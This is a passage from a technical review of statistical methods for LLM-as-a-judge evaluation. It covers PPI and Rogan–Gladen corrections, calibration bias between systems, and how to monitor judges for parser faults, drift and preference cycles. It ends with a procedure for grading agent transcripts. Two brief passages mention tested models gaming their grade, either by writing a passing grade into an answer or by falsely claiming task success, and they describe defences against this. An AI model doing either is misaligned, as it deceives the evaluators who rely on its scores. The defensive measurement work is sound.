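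Rogan–Gladen has one advantage over PPI, which is that the labelled outputs don't need the same mix of good and bad as the outputs under evaluation. Suppose a judge has a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.7, and the system's true rate is 50%. If 75% of the labelled outputs are acceptable, perhaps because they come from an older and better system, PPI gives 60% on average and Rogan–Gladen still gives 50%. PPI is also biased when the tester has deliberately collected extra examples of one class, unless they reweight the labels. But Rogan–Gladen needs the judge's TPR and TNR to be the same on both sets of outputs, and these rates can change with the kinds of output in each class.

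Most versions of PPI assume a sampling plan fixed in advance, as *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out. A platform that uses earlier votes to decide which models to compare next breaks this assumption, so it needs a modified method.

### How many labels a judge is worth

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for the number of human labels that would be as informative as PPI++:

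effective labels = m / (1 − ρ²(1 − m/N))

Here m is the number of labelled outputs, N is the total number of outputs, and ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. For yes/no verdicts, ρ² = J² × θ(1 − θ) / (p(1 − p)). In the example, ρ² is 0.66 for the accurate judge, so 200 labels are equivalent to about 440. For the lenient judge, ρ² is 0.05, so they are equivalent to about 209.

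Based on simulations, Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, where the average gain was about 1.6 times the number of labels. He advises dropping the judge if ρ² is below about 0.2. He also recommends at least 30 labels per experimental condition and reports no PPI results with fewer than 15.

Many judges of human preference fall short of this. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68.34% of comparisons between chatbots. If its errors are evenly balanced, J is about 0.37 and ρ² about 0.13, so adding the judge's predictions makes 100 human labels worth at most about 116. The paper uses a trained classifier to predict which comparisons the judge will get right, and leaves out the rest.

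Chen and colleagues tested the methods on human votes between Claude Opus 4 and each of three rivals, using 10% of the votes as labels. Their judges had a J between 0.14 and 0.46. The average 90% interval for the win rate was 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan–Gladen, which excludes almost nothing, and 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++. But 10% of the votes is only 41 to 49 labels per pair of models, and the textbook interval for that many labels, without the judge, is about 0.23 to 0.26 wide. The study doesn't include that comparison. PPI++ seems to have given narrower intervals than Rogan–Gladen mainly because it relied on the human votes, and the judges seem to have contributed little or nothing.

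In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) argue that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. They found even smaller savings in practice. The accurate judge in the example saves more than half because it is right about 94% of the time, while the system it grades is right 82% of the time. Evaluators of the newest models will rarely have a judge that much more accurate than the model, at least on tasks where judging an answer is about as hard as producing one.

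### Sharing one calibration between systems

A judge shrinks the difference between two systems by the factor J only if its error rates are the same for both. If the rates differ, the judge can create a difference where none exists. High agreement with people doesn't prevent this, because when a judge makes little random error, its systematic error looks statistically significant. In Arawjo's simulations, comparisons based on the raw verdicts of a biased yes/no judge with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 produced a false difference about 37% of the time, instead of the nominal 5%.

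One of his examples uses synthetic data to compare two versions of a tool that writes feedback on practice job interviews. The new version was truly 1.5 points better on a 25-point scale, but it wrote shorter texts and the judge was biased towards longer ones. The raw scores showed a difference of −0.08. With 15 human labels for each version, PPI estimated the true difference at +1.43, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

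PPI needed labels for both versions. With Rogan–Gladen, testers can be tempted to label one system's outputs and use the resulting TPR and TNR for every other system. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows what happens when the error rates aren't the same. If the tester corrects system A's score with rates measured on system B, the result is wrong by

[θ_A × (TPR_A − TPR_B) − (1 − θ_A) × (TNR_A − TNR_B)] / J_B

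Suppose θ_A is 0.70 and the judge's TPR is five points lower on A than on B. A's corrected score is then about 4 points too low if J is 0.85, and about 16 points too low if J is 0.22. More data can't remove this error, because it doesn't come from sampling. Changing the estimator doesn't help either. Fiedler proves that PPI++ reduces to Rogan–Gladen when its labels must come from another system.

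He tested this on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions. A judge saw a model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct option. The answer key gave the true accuracy. These are the differences in accuracy between Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge:

| Subject | True | Raw verdicts | Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's labels only | PPI++, labels for both |
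|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |
| Law | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 (−7.1 to +37.4) | +1.1 (−7.7 to +10.3) |
| Engineering | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 (+12.2 to +31.9) | +4.4 (−4.9 to +13.3) |
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

PPI++ used the same total number of labels, split between the two models. In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the shared calibration put it 33 points behind Qwen, with an interval far from zero. The judge recognised 99% of Qwen's correct reasoning but only 75% of Gemma's. By Fiedler's formula, this mismatch accounts for about 46 of the 52 points by which the shared calibration underestimated Gemma's accuracy.

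PPI++ got the direction right in biology but overstated the difference, and its interval excluded the true value. J was only 0.09 for Gemma, so the estimate relied almost entirely on the labelled questions. All these results use a single random split of the questions, so the miss may be due to an unlucky split.

In law, the raw difference between the two models' scores was almost exactly right, but only by luck. The judge scored both models at about 70%, when their true accuracies were 33% and 31%.

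To decide whether systems can share a calibration, Fiedler suggests measuring J separately for each and checking whether the difference could be zero. He treats this check as a warning sign, and it can miss serious problems. In engineering, the difference in J was −0.10, with an interval that included zero, but Gemma's TNR was 16 points lower and its TPR 5.5 points higher. These changes partly cancel in J but add up in the formula for the bias. A tester should therefore compare TPR and TNR separately. That requires labels for both systems, and for these two models those labels are all that PPI++ needs. Sharing a calibration saves labour only if the rates later stay the same for unlabelled systems.

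### When to leave the score uncorrected

Correcting a score for judge error can make it less accurate. As Fiedler notes, epidemiologists showed in 2003 that the Rogan–Gladen estimate can have a larger mean squared error than the raw one. Suppose a judge has a TPR and a TNR of 0.80 and the true rate is 60%. The raw score is 56%, 4 points too low. A score corrected using 40 random labels has a standard error of about 10 points, while an estimate from those labels alone has a standard error of about 8 points.

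This is a reason to check J and its interval before calculating anything else, but not a reason to trust the raw score, because the tester can't know that it happens to be close. If the interval for J includes zero, the calibration data are compatible with a judge whose verdicts carry no information, and dividing by J makes no sense. In Fiedler's biology test, calibrating the judge on Gemma's own answers gave an interval of 0 to 1 for Gemma's accuracy. Estimates below 0 or above 1 are another sign of trouble. Cutting them off at 0 or 1 makes them look like legitimate scores, so a tester who does this should report how often it happened.

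When the judge is weak and a random sample has human labels, the best score to publish is usually the average of those labels, with its own interval. Adding the lenient judge's 1,000 verdicts barely narrowed that interval. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) goes further, treating expert ratings as the standard for subjects such as safety and mental health, and accepting a judge in place of people only for well-defined, low-stakes tasks.

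Without trustworthy labels for the system under test, the tester may be unable to publish a true rate. The tester can still report that the judge passed 80% of outputs, call this the judge's pass rate instead of the system's accuracy, and give the counts behind the judge's TPR and TNR. If the judge had caught 5 of 20 unacceptable outputs on comparable material, readers could see that the 80% pass rate is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0 to about 61%.

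## Monitoring a judge in routine use

A judge's TPR and TNR apply to the judge, the software around it and the outputs as they were when the rates were measured. In a weekly evaluation, any of these can change without causing an error message. Collecting new human labels every week would be expensive, so testers need cheaper signs that something has gone wrong. The cheapest are in the evaluation software's logs.

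### Faults outside the model

The software has to build a prompt, call the judge and extract a verdict from its reply. A fault in any of these steps can give every item the same verdict, even if the model is judging well:

- **Unreadable replies.** If the software can't find a verdict and records a pass by default, a small change in how the judge formats its replies can make every item pass.
- **Truncation.** If the software shortens long prompts, the judge may get the instructions but not the answer. Written reasoning can also use up the output limit before the judge reaches a verdict, which is one reason Norman and colleagues switched reasoning off in several of their judges.
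- **Refusals.** A safety judge may decline to discuss harmful text. If the software counts a refusal as "harmless", it clears the very outputs the judge should catch.
- **Failed calls.** If the software records a 0 after an error, an outage at the company hosting the judge looks like a total failure of the system under test.

Yang and colleagues describe a fault of the first kind in their own work. They had two judges debate each pair of answers for up to three rounds. When the software couldn't read a verdict, it recorded A in the first round and kept the previous verdict in later rounds. It didn't save the raw replies or record which ones it couldn't read.

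When Qwen3-1.7B debated one of three much stronger models, accuracy rose by 29 to 32 points between the first round and the final verdict. Better parsing could produce such a rise without any useful debate. Suppose 40% of first-round replies are unreadable and count as votes for A, A is correct on half of those pairs, and the judges are right on 80% of the rest. First-round accuracy is then 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 68%. If every later reply is readable and the judges are still right 80% of the time, accuracy rises by 12 points. The weaker model may also have adopted the stronger one's verdicts. Qwen3-4B and GLM-5.1 together reached an accuracy of 0.897, close to the 0.900 that GLM-5.1 reached alone.

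UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) lists several scoring faults fixed in Inspect in September and early October. One scorer marked multiple-choice answers wrong if the letter was in bold or in mathematical formatting. Two others gave full marks whenever the reference answer was empty after clean-up. In some runs that tested several models, the wrong model graded the answers. Only the last fault involved a learned judge, but all of them produced scores that looked normal.

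Other problems come from settings that work as designed. If a grading template has a slot for a criterion and the dataset doesn't supply one, Inspect leaves the slot blank, so the judge has no standard to apply. By default, Inspect shows the judge only the original question and the final answer. UK AISI provides an option to include the full conversation, and the clinical tests with planted faults showed that this matters for agents.

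### Counting missing verdicts separately

UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* treats a grader model as part of the measuring instrument, so an item with an unreadable grade is left unscored, while an answer from the tested model in the wrong format counts as incorrect. Suppose four items produce one correct answer, one incorrect answer, one scoring error and one unreadable grade. If the run continues after the error, Inspect reports an accuracy of 1/2. Counting the scoring error and the unreadable grade as incorrect would give 1/4.

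Leaving out missing verdicts can still bias a score if they are more common in one class. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are harmful, and a judge refuses to grade 60 of the harmful ones but classifies everything else correctly. Counting refusals as harmless gives a harmful rate of 4.0%, and leaving them out gives 4.3%, when the true rate is 10%. The tester can show the uncertainty by calculating the rate twice, counting all missing verdicts first as harmless and then as harmful, which here gives a range of 4% to 10%. This range doesn't account for mistakes in the verdicts the judge did give.

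Averaging can hide missing verdicts too. If Inspect runs an item twice and gets one correct score and one unreadable verdict, it averages them to 1.0 by default and counts the item as scored. The grader could fail on half of all calls while the summary shows no unscored items. The scores for the separate runs still show the failures, so a tester should count them there.

Retries can cause a different bias. Inspect doesn't rerun the grader after an unreadable verdict, but if a call fails with an error, testers can have it rerun the whole item, so the tested model generates a new answer. If very long answers cause the errors, retrying will tend to replace them with shorter ones that the grader can handle.

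It also helps to record why a verdict is missing, because the fix depends on the cause. OpenAI's grader service has separate error flags for a reply it can't parse, a refusal by the grader, a server error and a truncated observation. In Inspect, a verdict outside the permitted grades also leaves the item unscored. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer* explains that the software won't fall back on an earlier grade in the grader's reasoning, which the grader might have considered and rejected.

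Usami and colleagues did not evaluate any judge with more than 1% invalid output. This limit excluded gpt-oss-20b from one of their experiments, although it had chosen the better answer 98% of the time. Even 1% invalid output matters when the tester is looking for something rare. If a judge flags 1% of outputs as harmful and gives no verdict on another 1%, the harmful rate could be twice the reported one.

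### What the verdicts show without labels

Testers can track several properties of valid verdicts without knowing which are right. The difficulty is that a change in the system under test can have the same effect as a fault in the judge:

| Signal | Possible fault in the judge | Change in the tested systems that looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate rises or falls | The judge has become more lenient or strict | A system has improved or got worse |
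| Scores have less spread | The judge uses fewer values | Answers have become more alike in quality |
| More invalid verdicts | The parser fails, or the judge refuses more often | Outputs are longer or more harmful |
| More verdicts flip when the order changes | The judge relies more on position | The two systems are closer in quality, so more pairs are nearly tied |
| More cycles in preferences | The judge has become less consistent | Several systems have become nearly equal |

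The pass rate can also stay almost the same when a judge gets much worse. Suppose 95% of outputs are acceptable, and a judge's TNR falls from 0.90 to 0.50 while its TPR stays at 0.95. The pass rate rises from 90.8% to 92.8%. With 1,000 outputs per run, two runs would differ by at least 2 percentage points about one time in eight even if nothing had changed.

A tester can grade last month's outputs again to tell whether the judge or the tested system has changed. UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* describes how to score stored outputs without generating them again, so only the judge has to be run. If the old outputs get different verdicts, the judge or its software has changed. If they get the same verdicts, the new outputs are different, but the tester still doesn't know whether their quality has changed or they are a kind of output the judge gets wrong.

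Some verdicts will change between runs even if the judge stays the same. Grader models often run at a non-zero temperature by default, and Inspect drops the temperature setting, with a warning, for OpenAI models using reasoning. A tester should therefore grade the stored outputs several times at the start to measure how much verdicts normally vary.

### Cycles in a judge's preferences

A cycle occurs when a judge prefers answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. At least one of these preferences must be wrong if the answers have a consistent order of quality. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, counted cycles in four judges' comparisons of summaries. Each of 30 documents had summaries from eight systems, which gives 56 possible groups of three per document. These are the results for coherence, with the last column showing how well each judge's ranking of the eight systems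 matched people's:

| Judge | Groups that form a cycle | Documents with a cycle | Highest rate in one document | Rank correlation with people (Kendall's τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.8% | 33.3% | 3.6% | 0.571 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.4% | 46.7% | 7.1% | 0.714 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.2% | 50.0% | 14.3% | 0.643 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 4.1% | 50.0% | 30.4% | 0.071 |

Across the study's four criteria, between 33% and 67% of documents had at least one cycle. Gupta and Kumar argue that the low average rates hide widespread inconsistency. For Llama, the average rate and the share of documents with a cycle measure the same thing in different units. A rate of 0.8% is about 0.45 cycles per document, and if those cycles were spread randomly across documents, about 36% of documents would have at least one.

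The argument is stronger for Mistral, which averaged 2.3 cycles per document. If those cycles were spread at random, about 90% of documents would have at least one, but only half did. In the worst document, 17 of the 56 groups (30%) formed cycles, slightly more than the 25% expected from a judge that picks at random. Some of this clustering is expected, because one reversed preference can create several cycles.

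A low cycle rate is poor evidence that a judge is accurate. About 96% of Mistral's groups were free of cycles, yet it ordered only 15 of the 28 pairs of systems as people did. A judge that always preferred the longer summary would produce no cycles. Removing cycles doesn't make the ranking accurate either. Gupta and Kumar tried an algorithm that finds the ranking contradicting the fewest of the judge's preferences. Its rankings agreed with people better than a simple count of wins did for only one of the four judges.

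### Prediction sets

The same study tested *conformal prediction*, which replaces a judge's single score with a set of plausible human scores. Setting it up requires labelled items, but a tester can then apply it to unlabelled ones. The researchers measured the distance between the judge's score and the rounded average human score on each labelled summary. They set q large enough to cover at least 90% of those distances, with a small correction for sample size. For a new summary, the set contains every score within q of the judge's. On a five-point scale with q = 1, a judge's score of 4 gives the set 3, 4 and 5.

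If the new items resemble the labelled ones, the set will contain the human score at least 90% of the time on average, though this isn't guaranteed for each item. The guarantee can also fail when the tested system changes. Of the five possible scores, the sets contained on average about 3 for relevance, 3.9 for coherence, and 4.9 for fluency and factual consistency. The fluency and factual consistency sets therefore excluded almost nothing.

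Gupta and Kumar recommend using set size to decide which items to send to people. Over all judges and criteria, set size had a rank correlation of 0.576 with the judge's error, but most of this correlation reflects differences between criteria. Within a criterion, the correlation was 0.34 for consistency, 0.16 for coherence, 0.15 for fluency and −0.01 for relevance.

This follows from the formula, which uses the same q for every item for a given judge and criterion. The size of the set therefore depends only on how close the judge's score is to an end of the scale. With q = 1, scores of 1 and 5 always give two values and the others always give three. The size gives no information beyond the score, so it can't show that one essay with a 4 is harder to judge than another.

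The size of a prediction set also doesn't show whether the judge can tell classes apart. If a judge always scores two points below people, its sets will be wide even though it ranks items perfectly. A judge that gives every item a 4 will have sets with a single score if people give nearly every item a 4, even though it doesn't tell any items apart. Prediction sets show how far a judge's scores typically are from human ones, but they can't replace TPR and TNR.

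### Repeating items with known verdicts

Items with known verdicts avoid the confusion between a worse judge and a different system, because the items don't come from the system under test. Suppose a tester adds 20 known-bad items to each run and investigates if the judge catches fewer than 15. If its errors are independent, the binomial distribution gives the chance of an alarm:

| Judge's TNR | Chance of an alarm in one run | Average number of runs until an alarm |
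|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.1% | 89 |
| 0.80 | 20% | 5 |
| 0.70 | 58% | 1.7 |
| 0.60 | 87% | 1.1 |
| 0.50 | 98% | 1.0 |

The check quickly detects a collapse but may take weeks to detect a moderate decline. With 100 items and an alarm when fewer than 83 are classified correctly, the false-alarm rate for a TNR of 0.90 is still about 1%, and a fall to 0.80 triggers an alarm in 73% of runs. At a false-alarm rate of 1.1% per run, a tester who runs the check weekly has about a 44% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

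These figures assume that each run uses new items or that the judge's errors vary at random. If the items stay the same and the judge is nearly deterministic, it will catch nearly the same ones every time. The tester should then compare verdicts item by item. A fall from 18 items caught to 15 wouldn't trigger the alarm, but it would mean that the verdicts on at least three items had changed, which may be well outside the judge's normal variation.

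The set also needs known-good items, because a judge that fails everything will catch all 20 bad ones. Both kinds of item should go through the same software as ordinary outputs, with response caching switched off. If caching is on, the software may return stored verdicts and the judge will appear not to have changed. Inspect's default templates avoid this by putting a new random code in every grading request, but a custom template may not.

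Known items become less useful with time. They may leak into a judge's training data, especially if they come from a public benchmark. Usami and colleagues say they can't rule this out for RewardBench 2. Developers may also adjust the judge's prompt until it catches these 20 items, without improving it on others. Even if the items stay secret, the tested systems may start making mistakes that the old items don't include. A tester can keep some items in reserve and replace a few each month. New and old items should run together at first, so that a change of items isn't mistaken for a change in the judge.

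### Why agreement among judges is weak evidence

Running a second judge and tracking how often the two agree is not a substitute for labels, because judges can agree often without telling the classes apart. Two judges that pass everything agree on every item, and two that each pass 95% of items at random agree on 90.5%. If both become more lenient, their agreement will probably rise.

Panels of judges share this weakness when their members make the same mistakes. Yang and colleagues built panels by sampling one model several times, then estimated the correlation (ρ) between the samples' errors. On LLMBar, ρ was 0.944 to 0.972 for panels of Qwen3 models and 0.664 to 0.706 for panels of MiniMax models. Adding votes made little difference. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy was 0.463 with one vote, 0.475 with three and 0.482 with five.

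They modelled this by assuming that each item has its own probability, q, that a vote will be correct. Across items, q follows a beta distribution with parameters ps and (1 − p)s, where p is the accuracy of a single vote and s = 1/ρ − 1. For three votes, the expected gain in accuracy works out as

p(1 − p)(2p − 1) × s² / ((s + 1)(s + 2))

For a judge that is right 80% of the time, a majority vote of three independent judgments would raise accuracy to 89.6%. If the judgments have a correlation (ρ) of 0.7, accuracy rises only to 80.5%, and with a ρ of 0.95, only to 80.01%. On LLMBar, the model that accounts for this correlation had a typical error of 0.008 in predicting a panel's accuracy, compared with 0.078 when assuming independence.

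These correlations are high partly because each panel repeats a single model, which tends to give the same answer each time. They don't measure how similar different models' errors are. But panels that mixed models also did worse than independent votes would have. Every invalid comment that got past all 14 of Jain and colleagues' judges would have looked like perfect agreement.

Disagreement between graders can still help a tester find doubtful items if the software keeps the individual votes. Inspect records them, and it gives a verdict only if more than half of the whole panel agrees. An unreadable reply doesn't count as a vote, but the number of votes required stays the same. If two graders in a panel of three give unreadable replies, the item is therefore unscored.

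### Published checklists and institutional practice

Norman and colleagues propose a "Minimum Viable Validation Protocol" with five steps to take before using a judge:

1. Report Cohen's kappa or a similar measure as the main result.
2. Show each pair of answers in both orders and report the position bias.
3. Run the judge at least three times at temperature 0, with caching switched off.
4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness.
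5. If repeatability is above 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

The protocol is specific and takes few resources to run, but it sets no minimum for kappa, so a tester could complete it with a judge whose kappa is 0. It also uses benchmarks instead of the outputs the judge will grade, and two of its steps don't apply to a judge that scores one answer at a time. It is meant for use before deployment, so it doesn't detect later changes in a hosted model.

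*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) asks a broader set of 45 questions about the context, the criteria, and the judge's development, settings and evaluation. Some cover issues that no reliability test can check, such as whether the concept should be evaluated at all, whose values the criteria reflect and what harm a wrong result could cause. Others ask for the judge's version and date of access, results that aren't averaged together, and plans for maintaining or retiring an evaluation that changes over time. The cards are mainly for documentation and don't set pass marks, so a tester could answer every question honestly about a judge that can't tell classes apart.

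Yang and colleagues' list of what to report is narrower and focuses more on implementation details. It includes the number of readable verdicts, the rule for handling unreadable ones, the raw replies, and the correlation between the judges' errors when a panel votes. Reporting these items would have made their own debate experiment interpretable.

UK AISI's guidance for Inspect overlaps most with this last list. It explains how to tell the tested model's failures from the grader's, how to make grading more repeatable, and how to stop a tested model from influencing its own grade. For example, Inspect takes only the last grade in the grader's reply, so a tested model can't easily pass by writing a passing grade in its answer. These precautions make verdicts traceable, but a judge that passes every answer would still satisfy all of them.

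UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports that the institute increasingly supplements pass rates by analysing agent transcripts, which record the task, the model's reasoning, its tool use and the results. This has helped it guard against problems that would undermine its claims about a model. For instance, a pass rate can't show whether an agent failed because it lacked the ability or because a tool was broken.

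### A procedure for grading agent transcripts

For a judge that decides whether an agent completed its task safely, a tester can combine these checks in order of cost:

1. **Account for every transcript.** Using the logs, check that scored, unscored and failed items add up to the total, and that the judge received the right criterion and the whole transcript. If many verdicts are missing, the tester can't report the score as a rate for all transcripts. If the judge saw only the final answer, the score can't support claims about the agent's actions.

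2. **Look at the spread of verdicts.** If nearly all are the same, the score can't show which of two agents is safer, whether the cause is the judge or a test that is too easy or too hard. Read a few transcripts before changing the judge.

3. **Grade a stored batch again.** This requires only more calls to the judge. If the pass rate varies by three points between repetitions, a difference of two points between agents is not evidence that one is better.

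4. **Hide the agent's actions.** Give the judge only the task and the final answer for some of the same transcripts. If its verdicts barely change, even when the actions contradict the answer, it is probably relying on the agent's own account. The tester then can't use it to detect false claims of success.

5. **Run known-good and known-bad transcripts.** These take time to build but are reusable. Include faults in the actions as well as in the final answer, and place some late in long transcripts. If the judge misses one kind of fault, a low reported rate of that fault means nothing. If it passed this check last month and fails now, scores since then are in doubt.

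6. **Have people label a random sample.** If the interval for J includes zero, the tester can't correct the judge's score and should report the human result instead.

7. **Label transcripts from each agent.** This is the most expensive check because every agent needs enough good and bad examples. If TPR or TNR differs between agents, the tester can't compare their raw scores or correct them all with the same two rates.
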